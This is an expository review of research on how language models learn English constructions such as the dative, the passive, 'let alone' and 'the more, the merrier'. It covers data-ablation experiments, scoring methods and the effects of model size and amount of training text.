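In the first alteration, Yao and colleagues took 32,850 examples of each dative form and added the opposite version of each, so that "I gave the dog a bone" appeared along with "I gave a bone to the dog". These pairs therefore gave no evidence for putting short phrases or living things first. The length effect fell by about half but remained clearly different from zero.

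Next they replaced every dative with its opposite form, so that the direct evidence favoured putting long phrases first. The length effect almost vanished. A model that learned only from datives should have preferred long phrases first about as strongly as the original model preferred short ones, so the reversed datives had roughly cancelled a short-first preference that came from somewhere else.

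Removing all datives left a length effect of −0.048. This effect might still have come from close relatives of the dative, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall" and "Jack sprayed the wall with the paint", so the researchers also removed every sentence in which a verb has two objects, or an object and a prepositional phrase. The effect was no weaker (−0.056).

In a sample of 4,000 sentences that their software had classed as free of datives, the researchers found one dative, which suggests that the software missed about 2,250 in the whole text. To offset these, they added the same number of reversed datives. They call 2,250 a conservative upper bound, but it is closer to a best guess. If the true number were three times as high, a sample of that size would still contain one or none about a fifth of the time. Even then, the missed datives would be only about 5% of those in the unaltered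 text, so they probably explain little of the remaining effect.

Datives seem to teach a model more when they agree with the rest of English than when they conflict with it. Compared with the model trained without datives, natural datives strengthened the short-first effect by 0.126, while the same number of reversed ones weakened it by only 0.036. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a separate regression, but it suggests that a model learns a construction faster when other sentences follow the same pattern.

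The balanced datives fit this idea too. They contained no length preference, yet models trained on them had a stronger preference (−0.081) than models that saw no datives (−0.048). Perhaps a model has to see both forms to learn that they are alternatives, and can then apply its general habit when choosing between them.

### Reordering the whole language

If the remaining effect comes from the general word order of English, changing that order should change the effect. Yao and colleagues started with the text that had no verbs with two following phrases. Software had already identified which words in each sentence depend on which others, so they could sort the phrases attached to each word by length while keeping each phrase intact.

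Putting short phrases first often changed nothing, because English already tends to put them first. For example, "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop" stays the same. Among sentences with any phrases to reorder, 53% were fully short-first and 16% were fully long-first. With long phrases first and verbs last, the example becomes "the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses". Speakers of some verb-final languages, such as Japanese, also tend to put long phrases before short ones.

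The models' dative preferences followed the word order of their training text. Models trained on short-first text preferred short phrases first (−0.064), those trained on random order had no clear preference (−0.017), and those trained on long-first, verb-final text preferred long phrases first (0.055). None of the four texts contained datives, apart from the few that the search missed. The results don't fit the explanation that models trained on the stranger texts lost the preference just because they learned everything badly. Long-first models predicted their own kind of text better than random-order models did, but had less of a short-first preference.

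The verb-final result is harder to interpret than the others because those models had to choose between two English sentences with the verb near the start, and both would be badly formed in the language they had learned. Still, the four models together are good evidence that word order elsewhere in a language can affect how a model handles a construction it has hardly seen.

### Where indirect evidence fails

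In Patil and colleagues' 2024 experiments, transformers trained without direct examples of a pattern lost little accuracy on average, but the loss varied widely between patterns. For sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain", where "even" cannot replace "only", accuracy fell from 92% to 63% after the researchers removed fewer than one training sentence in a thousand. They also removed passive sentences containing the verbs they planned to test. The models then had to distinguish "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" from the ungrammatical "Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina" using passives of other verbs and active uses of the same ones. Accuracy fell from about 71% to 61%.

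Removing direct examples can also lower a model's confidence without lowering its accuracy. For sentences such as "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue", the models always gave the version with "she" a higher probability than the version with "herself", with or without direct examples. But without them, the average gap between the two log probabilities fell from 8.3 to less than 5. A test that records only which sentence is more probable would miss this effect.

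Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text and tested whether a small masked model trained on it had learned how to use each word. For instance, if the training text said that some invented creatures "can reward themselves", the model should assign a higher probability to "themselves" than to "itself" in a new sentence about them.

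Each model saw up to 100 examples of an invented word. When the examples had the same structure as the test sentence but different surrounding words, models learned about half of the seven patterns. When the structure differed too, they rarely learned anything. In one case the examples made them worse. "Every lion hunts what no prey can" followed by an invented verb shows that the verb takes an object, because "what" is its object. But the verb comes at the end, and the more such sentences the models read, the more they favoured sentences with nothing after the verb.

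Some of this failure came from the invented words, which were bare labels with no plural endings. Oba and colleagues repeated three of the tests with pronounceable made-up words and ordinary endings. The models then chose correctly 81% to 91% of the time before seeing any added examples. Much of the indirect evidence that helps with a new English word apparently comes from its ending.

The two studies also tested different kinds of knowledge. A preference for short phrases is a tendency found in millions of sentences, while the number or gender of an invented noun is a fact about one word, which the model had to infer from at most 100 sentences. Yao and colleagues cite a similar finding that models seem largely to memorise the order of phrases such as "peanut butter and jelly" and to show little human-like preference in ordering new pairs.

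In 2026, Dai and colleagues looked for the sentences that helped models learn the same patterns. Direct examples typically made up only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than about a third. These low shares don't show that direct examples are unhelpful. Direct examples were more common among the most influential sentences than in the text as a whole, and three of the patterns have only a few hundred direct examples in the whole text, which could make up at most about 1% of the 60,000.

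Five patterns, including the passive, had enough direct examples for a further comparison. Removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences. But the researchers picked the direct examples at random and left the rest in the text, so the comparison was biased towards making the indirect sentences look more important.

### What the examples of a particular verb add

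A learner cannot work out from general habits which verbs are exceptions. For example, "The meeting lasted one hour" cannot become the passive "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Learners also can't rule out this passive just because they have never heard it, since most people have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, but they accept it.

Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, trained models on 100 million words of web text to find out how a learner could tell verbs that resist the passive from verbs that allow it. They measured how much less acceptable each of 28 verbs became in the passive. The models' scores correlated at 0.91 with those of 60 English speakers, so this much text contains enough evidence for these exceptions. On a broader set of 475 verbs, for which the human ratings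 were less reliable, the correlation was only 0.42.

They then cut the passive uses of ordinary verbs until they were as rare as those of "last", "cost" or "resemble". For example, they reduced the passives of "drop" from 1,146 to 18 and kept nearly all its active uses. Models trained on this text rated the passive of "drop" less acceptable, but still far more acceptable than that of "last". The 18 remaining examples may have helped, but the models probably learned this mostly from passives of other verbs and from the ways "drop" appears in active sentences.

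In another experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text, up to 2,000 times and only in active sentences. The more often it appeared, the less acceptable its passive was to the models. So a model can treat a missing form as evidence that the form is unacceptable, if the verb appears often enough. They also tested whether a verb's meaning matters, in particular whether its object undergoes a change. Putting "cost" and "resemble" into sentences taken from verbs like "hit" made the passives of "cost" and "resemble" slightly more acceptable, but the same change did not consistently help "last". The result for the invented verb is even less clear, because the paper's detailed results and general discussion report opposite directions for the effect of meaning.

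The dative also has exceptions. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books". Guo and colleagues tested an explanation from construction grammar called statistical preemption, in which learners come to avoid one form after hearing another where the first would have worked equally well. The 14 large models they tested assigned much higher surprisal (meaning lower probability) to the unusual form of a verb when the verb had one dominant alternative. For one version of Llama 2, the difference was 2.36 bits per word, compared with 0.91 for equally frequent verbs without such an alternative.

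The way Guo and colleagues grouped the verbs accounts for some of that gap, because a verb with no dominant form will show a smaller difference between its forms. Their better evidence comes from training the models further. Changing how often the competing form appeared shifted the models' preferences as predicted. But all the models had already learned from web-scale text, so the experiment does not show how many examples of "donate" a child would need.

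A model can learn some things about particular verbs from sentences outside the construction. When the recipient was a living thing, Yao and colleagues' models trained without datives still leaned towards the double-object form for "bring" and "write" and towards the prepositional form for "leave" and "sell". The unaltered model had similar but slightly stronger preferences. The models trained without datives must have learned most of their preferences from other sentences containing those verbs.

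## Do models that know the form of "let alone" know its meaning?

Small models can learn where "let alone" may go in a sentence without learning what it implies. *Unpacking Let Alone* tested models trained on 100 million words, which included only about 300 examples of the construction. They passed tests of its grammar 88% to 99% of the time. But after "I couldn't lift the red crate let alone the blue crate", they showed no sign of inferring that the blue crate is heavier. A 2026 study found that some larger models learn both, but learn the form long before the meaning. Those models have many more parameters and were trained on much more text, so the small models may have failed partly because of their size.

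### What a speaker has to know

"Let alone" puts two things on one scale, so anyone who accepts that a man didn't make colonel has even more reason to accept that he didn't make general. Fillmore and colleagues therefore call the claim before "let alone" the stronger of the two. Speakers often use the construction when someone else has raised the weaker claim. For example, a parent asked whether the children had breakfast on time might say "I barely got up in time to eat lunch, let alone cook breakfast", which answers the question and adds something more informative.

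The two claims must also belong to the same scale. In one of Fillmore and colleagues' examples, every scholar who knows Hittite knows Greek, and every scholar who knows Greek knows French. So it makes sense to say that someone can't read French, let alone Hittite, but not that they can't read Hittite, let alone French. "Fred doesn't have an odd number of books, let alone seventy-five" sounds strange, even though not having an odd number rules out having 75, because the two aren't ranked on a scale. It would sound fine in a lottery where every odd number wins a small prize and 75 wins the big one.

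Listeners can also work out the scale from the construction. If you hear "She didn't get to Berlin let alone Warsaw", you infer that she was travelling east. With the cities swapped, you infer that she was travelling west.

"Let alone" usually needs a negative setting, which can come from "doubt", "barely" or "too tired to" as well as from "not". In a cleft, a sentence with the frame "it's … that", "It's shrimp and squid that Max won't eat" is grammatical, but "It's shrimp let alone squid that Max won't eat" is not. "Let alone" also can't normally join two full clauses, so "Max won't eat shrimp let alone Minnie will" is ungrammatical, though "Max won't eat shrimp but Minnie will" is fine.

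### Testing the form

*Unpacking Let Alone* trained two models on the 2023 BabyLM corpus, each from a different random starting point. The models had the same design and size as Misra and Mahowald's.

For each test, the researchers altered a sentence in one way and did the same to a matching sentence with "and". The test of negation uses four sentences:

- Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box.
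- Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box. (ungrammatical)
- Max couldn't lift the red box and the blue box.
- Max could lift the red box and the blue box.

They scored each sentence with SLOR, which corrects its log probability for word frequency and length, and calculated how much the alteration lowered the score:

effect = SLOR(original sentence) − SLOR(altered sentence)

A model passes if the effect is at least as large with "let alone" as with "and". The researchers also ran each item with the colours swapped, and counted it as correct only if the model passed both times. A model that guessed would pass each version half the time and both 25% of the time.

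| Alteration | Example | Grammatical? | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the negation | I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate | No | 98.6 |
| Make it a cleft | It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift | No | 96.5 |
| Join full clauses | She couldn't lift the blue crate let alone she couldn't lift the red crate | No | 88.1 |
| Join verb phrases | I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone lift the red crate | Yes | 31.1 |
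| Leave out the verb | I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate | Yes | 37.5 |

The last two rows are controls. Their alterations are acceptable with "let alone", so a model that knows the construction should score near 25% on them. The models came fairly close to that score, which suggests that they had not simply learned to penalize any change to a sentence with "let alone".

### Testing the meaning

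For the meaning test, the researchers followed each sentence with one of two statements and compared their scores. After "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", the black pair must be the more expensive one:

- The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses. (correct)
- The red sunglasses are more expensive than the black sunglasses. (wrong)

If "and" replaces "let alone" in the sentence, neither statement follows from it. The two statements contain the same words, so SLOR's corrections cancel out, leaving a comparison of their probabilities.

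The researchers chose colours because small models have little knowledge of the world. A model could get "shrimp, let alone squid" wrong because it lacks the information that people find squid stranger. An item's colour doesn't indicate its price or weight, so only "let alone" can show which item is further along the scale.

The models scored 4.9% on 16,887 items, far below the 25% they would get by guessing. They could score this low without having learned the opposite meaning. Suppose a model slightly prefers "The blue crate is heavier than the red crate" whatever the earlier sentence says, and "let alone" strengthens this preference a little more than "and" does. The table shows the result for the two versions of an item.

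| Earlier sentence | Correct statement | Statement the model favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift the red crate let alone the blue crate | Blue is heavier | Blue is heavier | Pass |
| I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate | Red is heavier | Blue is heavier | Fail |

The model is right half the time but never gets both versions right, so it scores 0%. Even a very small preference can produce this result, since the score ignores its size. The differences the researchers measured between correct and wrong statements were close to zero. If the models were right on half of the single comparisons, a score of 4.9% would mean that they got exactly one of the two versions right in about 90% of items.

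Several wordings did score above chance. The ten best included sentences about houses that are "further away", sunglasses that are "cheaper" and crates that are "lighter". The researchers suggest that the models may have some knowledge of "let alone" that works only with particular words. But each wording was tested on only dozens of examples, so the best ten of many will include some that scored well by luck. In six of the ten, the correct statement names the two objects in the same order as the earlier sentence ("The red crate is lighter than the blue crate"), so a model could get those right by repeating the order it has just seen.

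GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 94% on the same items, but its test was easier. The prompt told it to act as a linguistic annotator who must understand "let alone", and then asked which of two statements was more likely to be true. The result shows that a language model can answer most of the items correctly, but not how GPT-4.1 would score if the researchers compared probabilities, as they did for the small models.

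### Removing "let alone" from the training text

The researchers also trained models on filtered text to find out where the models' knowledge of the form came from. They first removed every sentence containing "let alone" or a similar phrase ("much less", "never mind" or "not to mention"). They then also removed comparisons with "more than" and "less than". In three further versions of the text, they removed every sentence containing the word "let", the word "alone" or either word.

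| Sentences removed | Number removed | Negation | Clefts | Full clauses | Verb phrases (control) | Missing verb (control) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.6 | 96.5 | 88.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone" and similar phrases | 2,312 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 97.6 | 39.8 | 58.1 | 9.3 |
| The same, plus comparisons | About 70,000 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 37.0 | 42.4 | 11.2 |
| All with "let" | About 165,000 | 71.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
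| All with "alone" | About 16,000 | 85.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| All with either word | About 180,000 | 62.9 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

Models that had never seen "let alone" still did well on its grammar, and their score for full clauses went up. The researchers conclude that the models relied on indirect evidence, as other small models did for "a beautiful five days". Each test combines "let alone" with a common pattern. For example, a model that has read many clefts may have learned which kinds of phrase can go in a cleft, and "X let alone Y" is not one of them.

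The tests may be easier to pass than they look, because they only compare "let alone" with "and". To pass the cleft test, a model only needs to know that "let alone" does not behave like "and", which might be true of any unfamiliar phrase in that position. The controls should catch this, and one is somewhat concerning. Without examples of the construction, the score for "let alone you the red crate" rose from 37.5% to 58.1%, so the models more often treated an acceptable sentence as a bad one. The 300 or so examples may teach a model more about what "let alone" allows than about what it forbids.

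Removing "let" or "alone" entirely from the training text made most scores fall sharply. The researchers suggest that models may build the construction partly from what they know about the two words. That would be surprising for construction grammar, because neither word has its usual meaning in "let alone". The researchers also warn that SLOR may have caused the drop, because it corrects for word frequency and a word missing from the training text has no frequency.

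The second explanation fits the table better. The score for "let alone lift the red crate" should be about 25% even for a model that knows nothing about the construction, but it fell to about 5% when either word was missing. SLOR also averages over the words of a sentence, so an unseen word with an extremely low score lowers the average of a short sentence more than that of a long one. Four of the five alterations make the sentence longer, which would make the altered version score better. Removing the negation makes it shorter, and that is the only test on which these models stayed well above chance. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about how models learn "let alone".

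The negation test has another weakness. Models that had seen neither "let" nor "alone" still scored 62.9% on it. The researchers suggest this comes from "and", which is slightly odd after a negative because English speakers often prefer "or", as in "I couldn't lift the red box or the blue box". The same oddity probably explains part of the unfiltered models' 98.6% score.

The models scored below chance on meaning with every version of the training text. The best score, 11.2%, came from the models trained without "let alone" or ordinary comparisons with "more than", so it can hardly reflect knowledge of the meaning.

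### Items with a natural scale

The results on the colour items don't show whether the models fail to understand "let alone" at all or understand it only when the scale is obvious. A crate's being green rather than orange doesn't suggest that it is heavier. English speakers can infer a scale from the construction, as with Berlin and Warsaw, so a model with full knowledge of "let alone" should pass. But people usually hear the phrase used about things they can already rank, such as a nickel and ten dollars.

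Scivetti and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the colour test, therefore wrote new items in which the scale is clear. They used four constructions ("let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind") and four scales of adjectives:

| Scale | Sentence patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good to bad | 112 | We couldn't cook a bad meal, let alone a great one |
| Small to large | 60 | You couldn't pick up a tiny rock, let alone a huge one |
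| Beautiful to ugly | 24 | You couldn't paint an ugly picture, let alone a gorgeous one |
| Bright to dim | 2 | They couldn't see a bright light, let alone a dim one |

These patterns produced about 3,500 pairs of sentences for each construction. More than half of the patterns concern good and bad things, so the results depend heavily on that scale.

Because clear scales let a model rely on world knowledge, the researchers compare each item with its "or" version. Suppose a model gives these log probabilities (the numbers are invented) to "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and to the same statement with "harder":

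| Earlier sentence | "Easier" | "Harder" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one | −21 | −23 | 2 |

The model prefers "easier" after both sentences, but more strongly after "let alone", so it passes. If the gap after "or" had been 5, it would have failed, even though it would still have preferred the correct statement both times. Guessing would score 50%, because each item has one comparison. For masked models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the words that differ, "easier" and "harder".

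The test counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so a high score means that "let alone" reliably affects a model's predictions, but the effect may be weak.

### Which models passed

Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 models with 68 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows scores for some of them, averaged over the four constructions. Chance is 50% on both tests. The form test uses the negation and full-clause alterations, and one that moves both phrases to the front ("A tiny rock, let alone a huge one, I couldn't lift").

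| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 110 million | 3 billion | 84.9 | 49.6 |
| ModernBERT (base) | 110 million | 2 trillion | 98.8 | 33.9 |
| OPT | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4 | 50.9 |
| Ettin, masked | 150 million | 2 trillion | 94.8 | 78.0 |
| ModernBERT (large) | 375 million | 2 trillion | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| Ettin, masked | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
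| Ettin, left-to-right | 400 million | 2 trillion | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Ettin, left-to-right | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Almost every model did well on form, including Pythia's 70-million-parameter version (95.7%), but the scores for meaning ranged from 32% to 96.5%. The base version of BERT fills in the words "let" and "alone" with a probability of 99.9%, yet it does no better than chance at working out what they imply.

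Only three of the 36 models scored above 90% on meaning: the masked Ettin with 400 million parameters, the left-to-right Ettin with 1 billion, and the largest Pythia. So a model far smaller than the best commercial ones can learn what "let alone" means, which earlier tests had not shown. But a masked Ettin with 1 billion parameters scored only 71.9%, and OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of training text, scored 63.9%.

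Scivetti and colleagues report that no human-scale model scored above chance on meaning, but they give no figures for those models. The 36 models they list all learned from at least 3 billion tokens, 30 times the human-scale limit. Their claim is still consistent with the 4.9% on the colour items, so clearer scales do not seem to have helped.

### Form before meaning

Scivetti and colleagues tested checkpoints of the three best models to see when models learn each kind of knowledge. They used 19 checkpoints from across the whole training of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter version and the first 50 from each of the two Ettin models.

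Pythia's score on form peaked much earlier than its score on meaning. The researchers also tracked two broader tests, BLiMP, which covers general grammar, and COMPS, which covers the properties of kinds of things. Scores on both levelled off well before Pythia's score on the meaning of "let alone" and related constructions rose above chance. So Pythia had already learned most of its general grammar when it began to learn what these constructions imply.

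Pythia learned "let alone" earlier than the other three phrases, probably because it is the least ambiguous and the most common. All 100 examples of "let alone" sampled from a large collection of American English were uses of the construction, compared with 44 of 100 for "much less", 38 for "not to mention" and 31 for "never mind". Pythia's training text has about 290 examples of "let alone" per 100 million tokens, which is close to the rate in the BabyLM corpus, but over 260 billion tokens that adds up to roughly 750,000 examples.

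The researchers also reversed the items, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". This implies that the huge rock would be easier to lift, contrary to common sense. A model that understands the construction should still favor "easier" for the huge rock more than it does when "or" replaces "let alone". Pythia did this nearly as well on the reversed items as on the ordinary ones, and its scores on both rose along similar paths. The Ettin models had early bursts of success on the ordinary items but not on the reversed ones. At that stage they were probably relying on what they had learned about rocks, with "let alone" only strengthening an existing expectation.

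Ettin's evidence about timing is limited. Its checkpoints are 8 to 9 billion tokens apart, so even the earliest comes after more than 80 times as much text as a human-scale model is trained on. Its scores also jumped up and down between checkpoints.

The form tests check whether "let alone" fits with patterns such as negation, while the meaning tests cover the sizes and qualities of things. Scivetti and colleagues point out that these draw on different parts of the language, so a model might learn one earlier simply because its test is easier. We therefore can't conclude that models must learn form first.

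### Does the meaning depend on knowledge of the world?

If a model needs to know about rocks and their weights before it can interpret "let alone", the two kinds of knowledge should improve together. Scivetti and colleagues compared Pythia's scores on "let alone" with its scores on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge in areas such as physical relations and material properties. Almost every score rises during training, which would make them all look related, so they correlated the changes in scores from one checkpoint to the next.

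Gains in meaning had a correlation of 0.48 (the maximum is 1) with gains on EWoK's questions about physical relations, but almost none with gains in form or on BLiMP. This fits the idea that models learn the meaning of "let alone" as part of learning about the world rather than learning grammar.

The evidence is weak, however. Nineteen checkpoints give only 18 changes, and with so few, a correlation of 0.48 would arise by chance nearly one time in twenty. The researchers looked at several areas of EWoK and highlighted this one, which makes a chance result more likely. They also say their evidence is not causal. Showing that a model needs physical knowledge to understand "let alone" would require removing that knowledge from its training text and seeing whether the meaning score fell.

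### Too small, or too little text?

These studies don't show that 100 million words are too few to learn what "let alone" means, because the models trained on that much text are also small. The models in *Unpacking Let Alone* had 97 million parameters, and GPT-BERT, the strongest of the small models tested on constructions, has 119 million. Models of that size usually fail the meaning test however much text they are trained on.

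Scivetti and colleagues list 18 models with fewer than 400 million parameters, only four of which scored above 60% on meaning. Of the 18 larger models, 15 did. When the researchers analysed size, amount of training text and type of model together, only size had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.011). The amount of text was significant when they analysed it separately (p = 0.034), but its effect was smaller.

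The Pythia models make the best comparison because all eight trained on the same text, so the amount of text cannot explain the differences in their scores. The three smallest, with 70 to 410 million parameters, scored between 36% and 52% on meaning. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 71%, the 1.4-billion model only 57%, and the three largest between 82% and 97%.

OPT's 125-million-parameter version is the closest match to the human-scale models, since it has the same design and is only slightly larger. It trained on 1,800 times as much text, yet it scored 50.9%. The human-scale models would probably have failed even with far more training text, so their failure is weak evidence about how much text a learner needs.

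Model size does not fully explain performance on the meaning test. The largest version of Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, failed the test early in training, when it had been trained on relatively little text. Among masked models with 300 to 400 million parameters, the score rose with the amount of training text: 49.5% for BERT, 66.9% for RoBERTa and 84.8% for ModernBERT. These three models also differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more text helps once a model is large enough.

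The informative test would be of a large model trained on as much text as a child hears, but Scivetti and colleagues' list does not include one. An early Pythia checkpoint is not a good substitute, because it has seen each sentence only about once and is only partway through training, while human-scale models usually go through their text many times. The BabyLM results only hint that size could help. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) links higher scores to more computation, but entrants can use more computation by making more passes through the text as well as by training larger models. The general tests also do not cover "let alone". If a billion-parameter model trained on the BabyLM corpus passed the meaning test, that could settle part of the question. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed by memorising the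 text.

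## Is meaning harder than form for other constructions?

Language models also do worse on meaning than on form in most tests of other constructions. The largest such test, CxMP, covers nine constructions, and human-scale models score close to chance on it. So does the smaller version of RoBERTa, which learned from about 30 billion words. But tests of meaning are usually more demanding than tests of form, because the model has to relate two sentences and keep track of who did what. So some of the gap may come from the tests rather than from what the models have learned.

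### Who provided the receipt?

Oba and Sugawara built CxMP around "let alone", "the more, the merrier", the conative ("He kicked at the ball"), the "way" construction, the double-object form and four patterns that English speakers use all the time:

- the resultative, in which an action changes something's state ("She wiped the table clean")
- caused motion ("He rolled the barrel into the cellar")
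- intransitive motion ("The children ran to the gate")
- a pattern with "with", in which one person supplies another ("Gianna left Nancy with a receipt")

Two statements follow each sentence, and the model should find the correct one more probable. The verb "leave" doesn't normally mean "supply", so a model has to use the whole pattern to work out that Gianna provided the receipt. Oba and Sugawara ask about both people and then swap the names, which produces four items:

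| Sentence | "The one who … the receipt is" | Correct | Model that picks the first person | Model that picks the second person | Model that always picks Gianna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | provided | Gianna | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | received | Nancy | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | provided | Nancy | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
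| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | received | Gianna | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each shortcut gets exactly half the items right, so none beats guessing. Other versions use men's names, nouns such as "teacher" and "student", or labels such as "Name A", bringing the total to about 43,000 pairs.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote the sentences from templates. To check them, Oba and Sugawara gave 896 items to 168 native English speakers, with three speakers judging each item. The majority nearly always chose the intended statement, and all three speakers agreed on 84% of the items. For the conative, however, the majority was right on only 68% of the items and all three agreed on 45%, so a low score on the conative is weak evidence about a model's ability.

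### Scores from small models to large ones

The human-scale models in the study were BabyLM models and BabyBERTa, a small masked model that learned from language addressed to children. On many of the constructions they scored near 50%, which is what guessing would give. Several models with far more training text did only slightly better:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Type | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
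| RoBERTa (base) | 125 million | 160 GB | Masked | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 355 million | 160 GB | Masked | 67.4 |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 345 million | 40 GB | Left-to-right | 53.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 825 GB | Left-to-right | 54.4 |

Reading far more text than a child hears does not guarantee that a model learns the meaning of these constructions either. The large version of RoBERTa learned from the same text as the base version and scored ten points higher, which suggests that size matters here, as it did for "let alone". Pythia did worse than both, though it learned from five times as much text. Oba and Sugawara suggest that masked models such as RoBERTa benefit from seeing the words on both sides of a gap, but they had to score masked models differently from models like Pythia, so the comparison is not exact.

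To see the effect of more text, they tested a family of open models trained on different amounts. Between 50 billion and 300 billion tokens, the average improved only a little, and a few constructions got slightly worse. Between 300 billion and a trillion, all of them improved. This range starts at about 500 times the human-scale limit, so it can't show whether a better learner could learn the constructions from as much text as a child hears.

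Understanding remained limited for some constructions even in large models such as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Scores on the "way" construction showed no clear trend as model size increased. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised Llama's scores on patterns built around a verb, such as the resultative, but lowered them on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

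Oba and Sugawara also tested GPT-5, but its results are not comparable with those of the other models. They could not read its probabilities, so they prompted it to choose between two labelled options. GPT-5 had also written the sentences, an advantage no other model had.

### Meaning keeps improving after grammar levels off

Oba and Sugawara compared CxMP with BLiMP, the standard test of general grammar, on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The models scored about 80% on BLiMP after 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two after that. Their CxMP scores rose gradually from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training, at 4 to 5 trillion.

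The best human-scale models match much larger ones on BLiMP, so grammar does not require fifty billion tokens of text. The OLMo results show the order in which large models improve on two tests when they train on new text throughout.

Oba and Sugawara also measured how much the models relied on shortcuts at each checkpoint, using the difference between a model's scores on matched versions of an item. For instance, a model that always picks the first person scores 100% on "provided" and 0% on "received", so its average is 50% but the difference is 100 points. These differences were small at first, grew during training and shrank again towards the end. The models apparently began by answering at random, then relied on shortcuts and finally made more use of the sentence.

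The models' biases varied with the type of noun. When Oba and Sugawara swapped the people in a sentence, scores changed most for common nouns. In "The student taught the teacher English", a model may name the teacher as the one who taught because teachers usually do. The gap between questions with verbs such as "provided" and "received" was clearest for artificial labels, which give a model little information except their position in the sentence.

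A model that gets nearly everything right cannot score very differently on different versions, so the shortcuts have to fade as scores approach 100%. The rise in the middle is more informative, because random answers would not have produced it. It also means that a model scoring slightly above 50% can have a strong but wrong habit.

### When the nouns and verbs are invented

People can get some meaning from a pattern even when its words mean nothing. In a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, people interpreted sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax", and their judgments matched much of what linguists say each pattern means. Oba and Sugawara did something similar with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They replaced the content words in four of the constructions with invented ones and kept the articles and endings such as "-ed".

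The scores fell markedly for all four constructions, to only slightly above chance. They fell less for the two motion patterns, which contain words like "to" that were not replaced. Llama therefore seems to get much of the meaning from the nouns and verbs, and from small words that signal movement. In Kako's experiment, by contrast, such small words made little difference to people.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, and Oba and Sugawara give some of the reasons. Sentences full of invented words are unnatural, so testing with them may underestimate what a model knows. Invented words also remove information that readers normally combine with the pattern, and a learner may know a construction well without being able to understand it from the pattern alone.

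Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, got a more favourable result with a different task. They studied coercion, in which a construction forces a new reading on a word that doesn't fit. For example, "I drank the bottle" makes sense only if "the bottle" means its contents. Larger models recognised such readings, even with invented words. The clash may help by showing which word needs a new interpretation, and a sentence like Kako's has no such clash.

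### "The more, the merrier"

The contrast between form and meaning goes back to an earlier study of the comparative correlative, which its researchers published in 2022 and extended the next year. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining pretrained language models’ understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, began with the form. They wrote sentence pairs that contain the same words in a different order:

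- "The harder the two cats fight" (half of a comparative correlative)
- "The harder two fight the cats" (not one)

They then trained a classifier on the internal numbers of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later masked model. It could tell the two kinds of sentence apart from the third layer onwards. When they repeated this with real web sentences, including look-alikes such as "Subtract the smaller from the larger", accuracy was 80% or more from the middle layers on.

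To test whether the model understood the meaning, they gave it two rules, such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are". They then added a fact, "Terry is stronger than John", and a conclusion with a hidden word, "Terry will be ___ than John". A model that understands the construction should prefer "faster" to "slower". They generated 144,800 such texts from 20 adjectives with their opposites and 33 names.

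| Model | Wrong adjective nearer the gap (% correct) | Correct adjective nearer the gap (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 37.7 | 64.6 |
| BERT (large) | 36.9 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 55.7 | 68.0 |

Both versions of BERT mostly repeated the nearer adjective. They also preferred particular adjectives regardless of the rules. Weissweiler and colleagues showed this by swapping "faster" and "slower" in the rules, so that the other word became correct. The swap changed a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 76% of cases for BERT's base version. That is the highest possible figure given the model's accuracy of about 38% both before and after the swap, so it never got the same item right both times.

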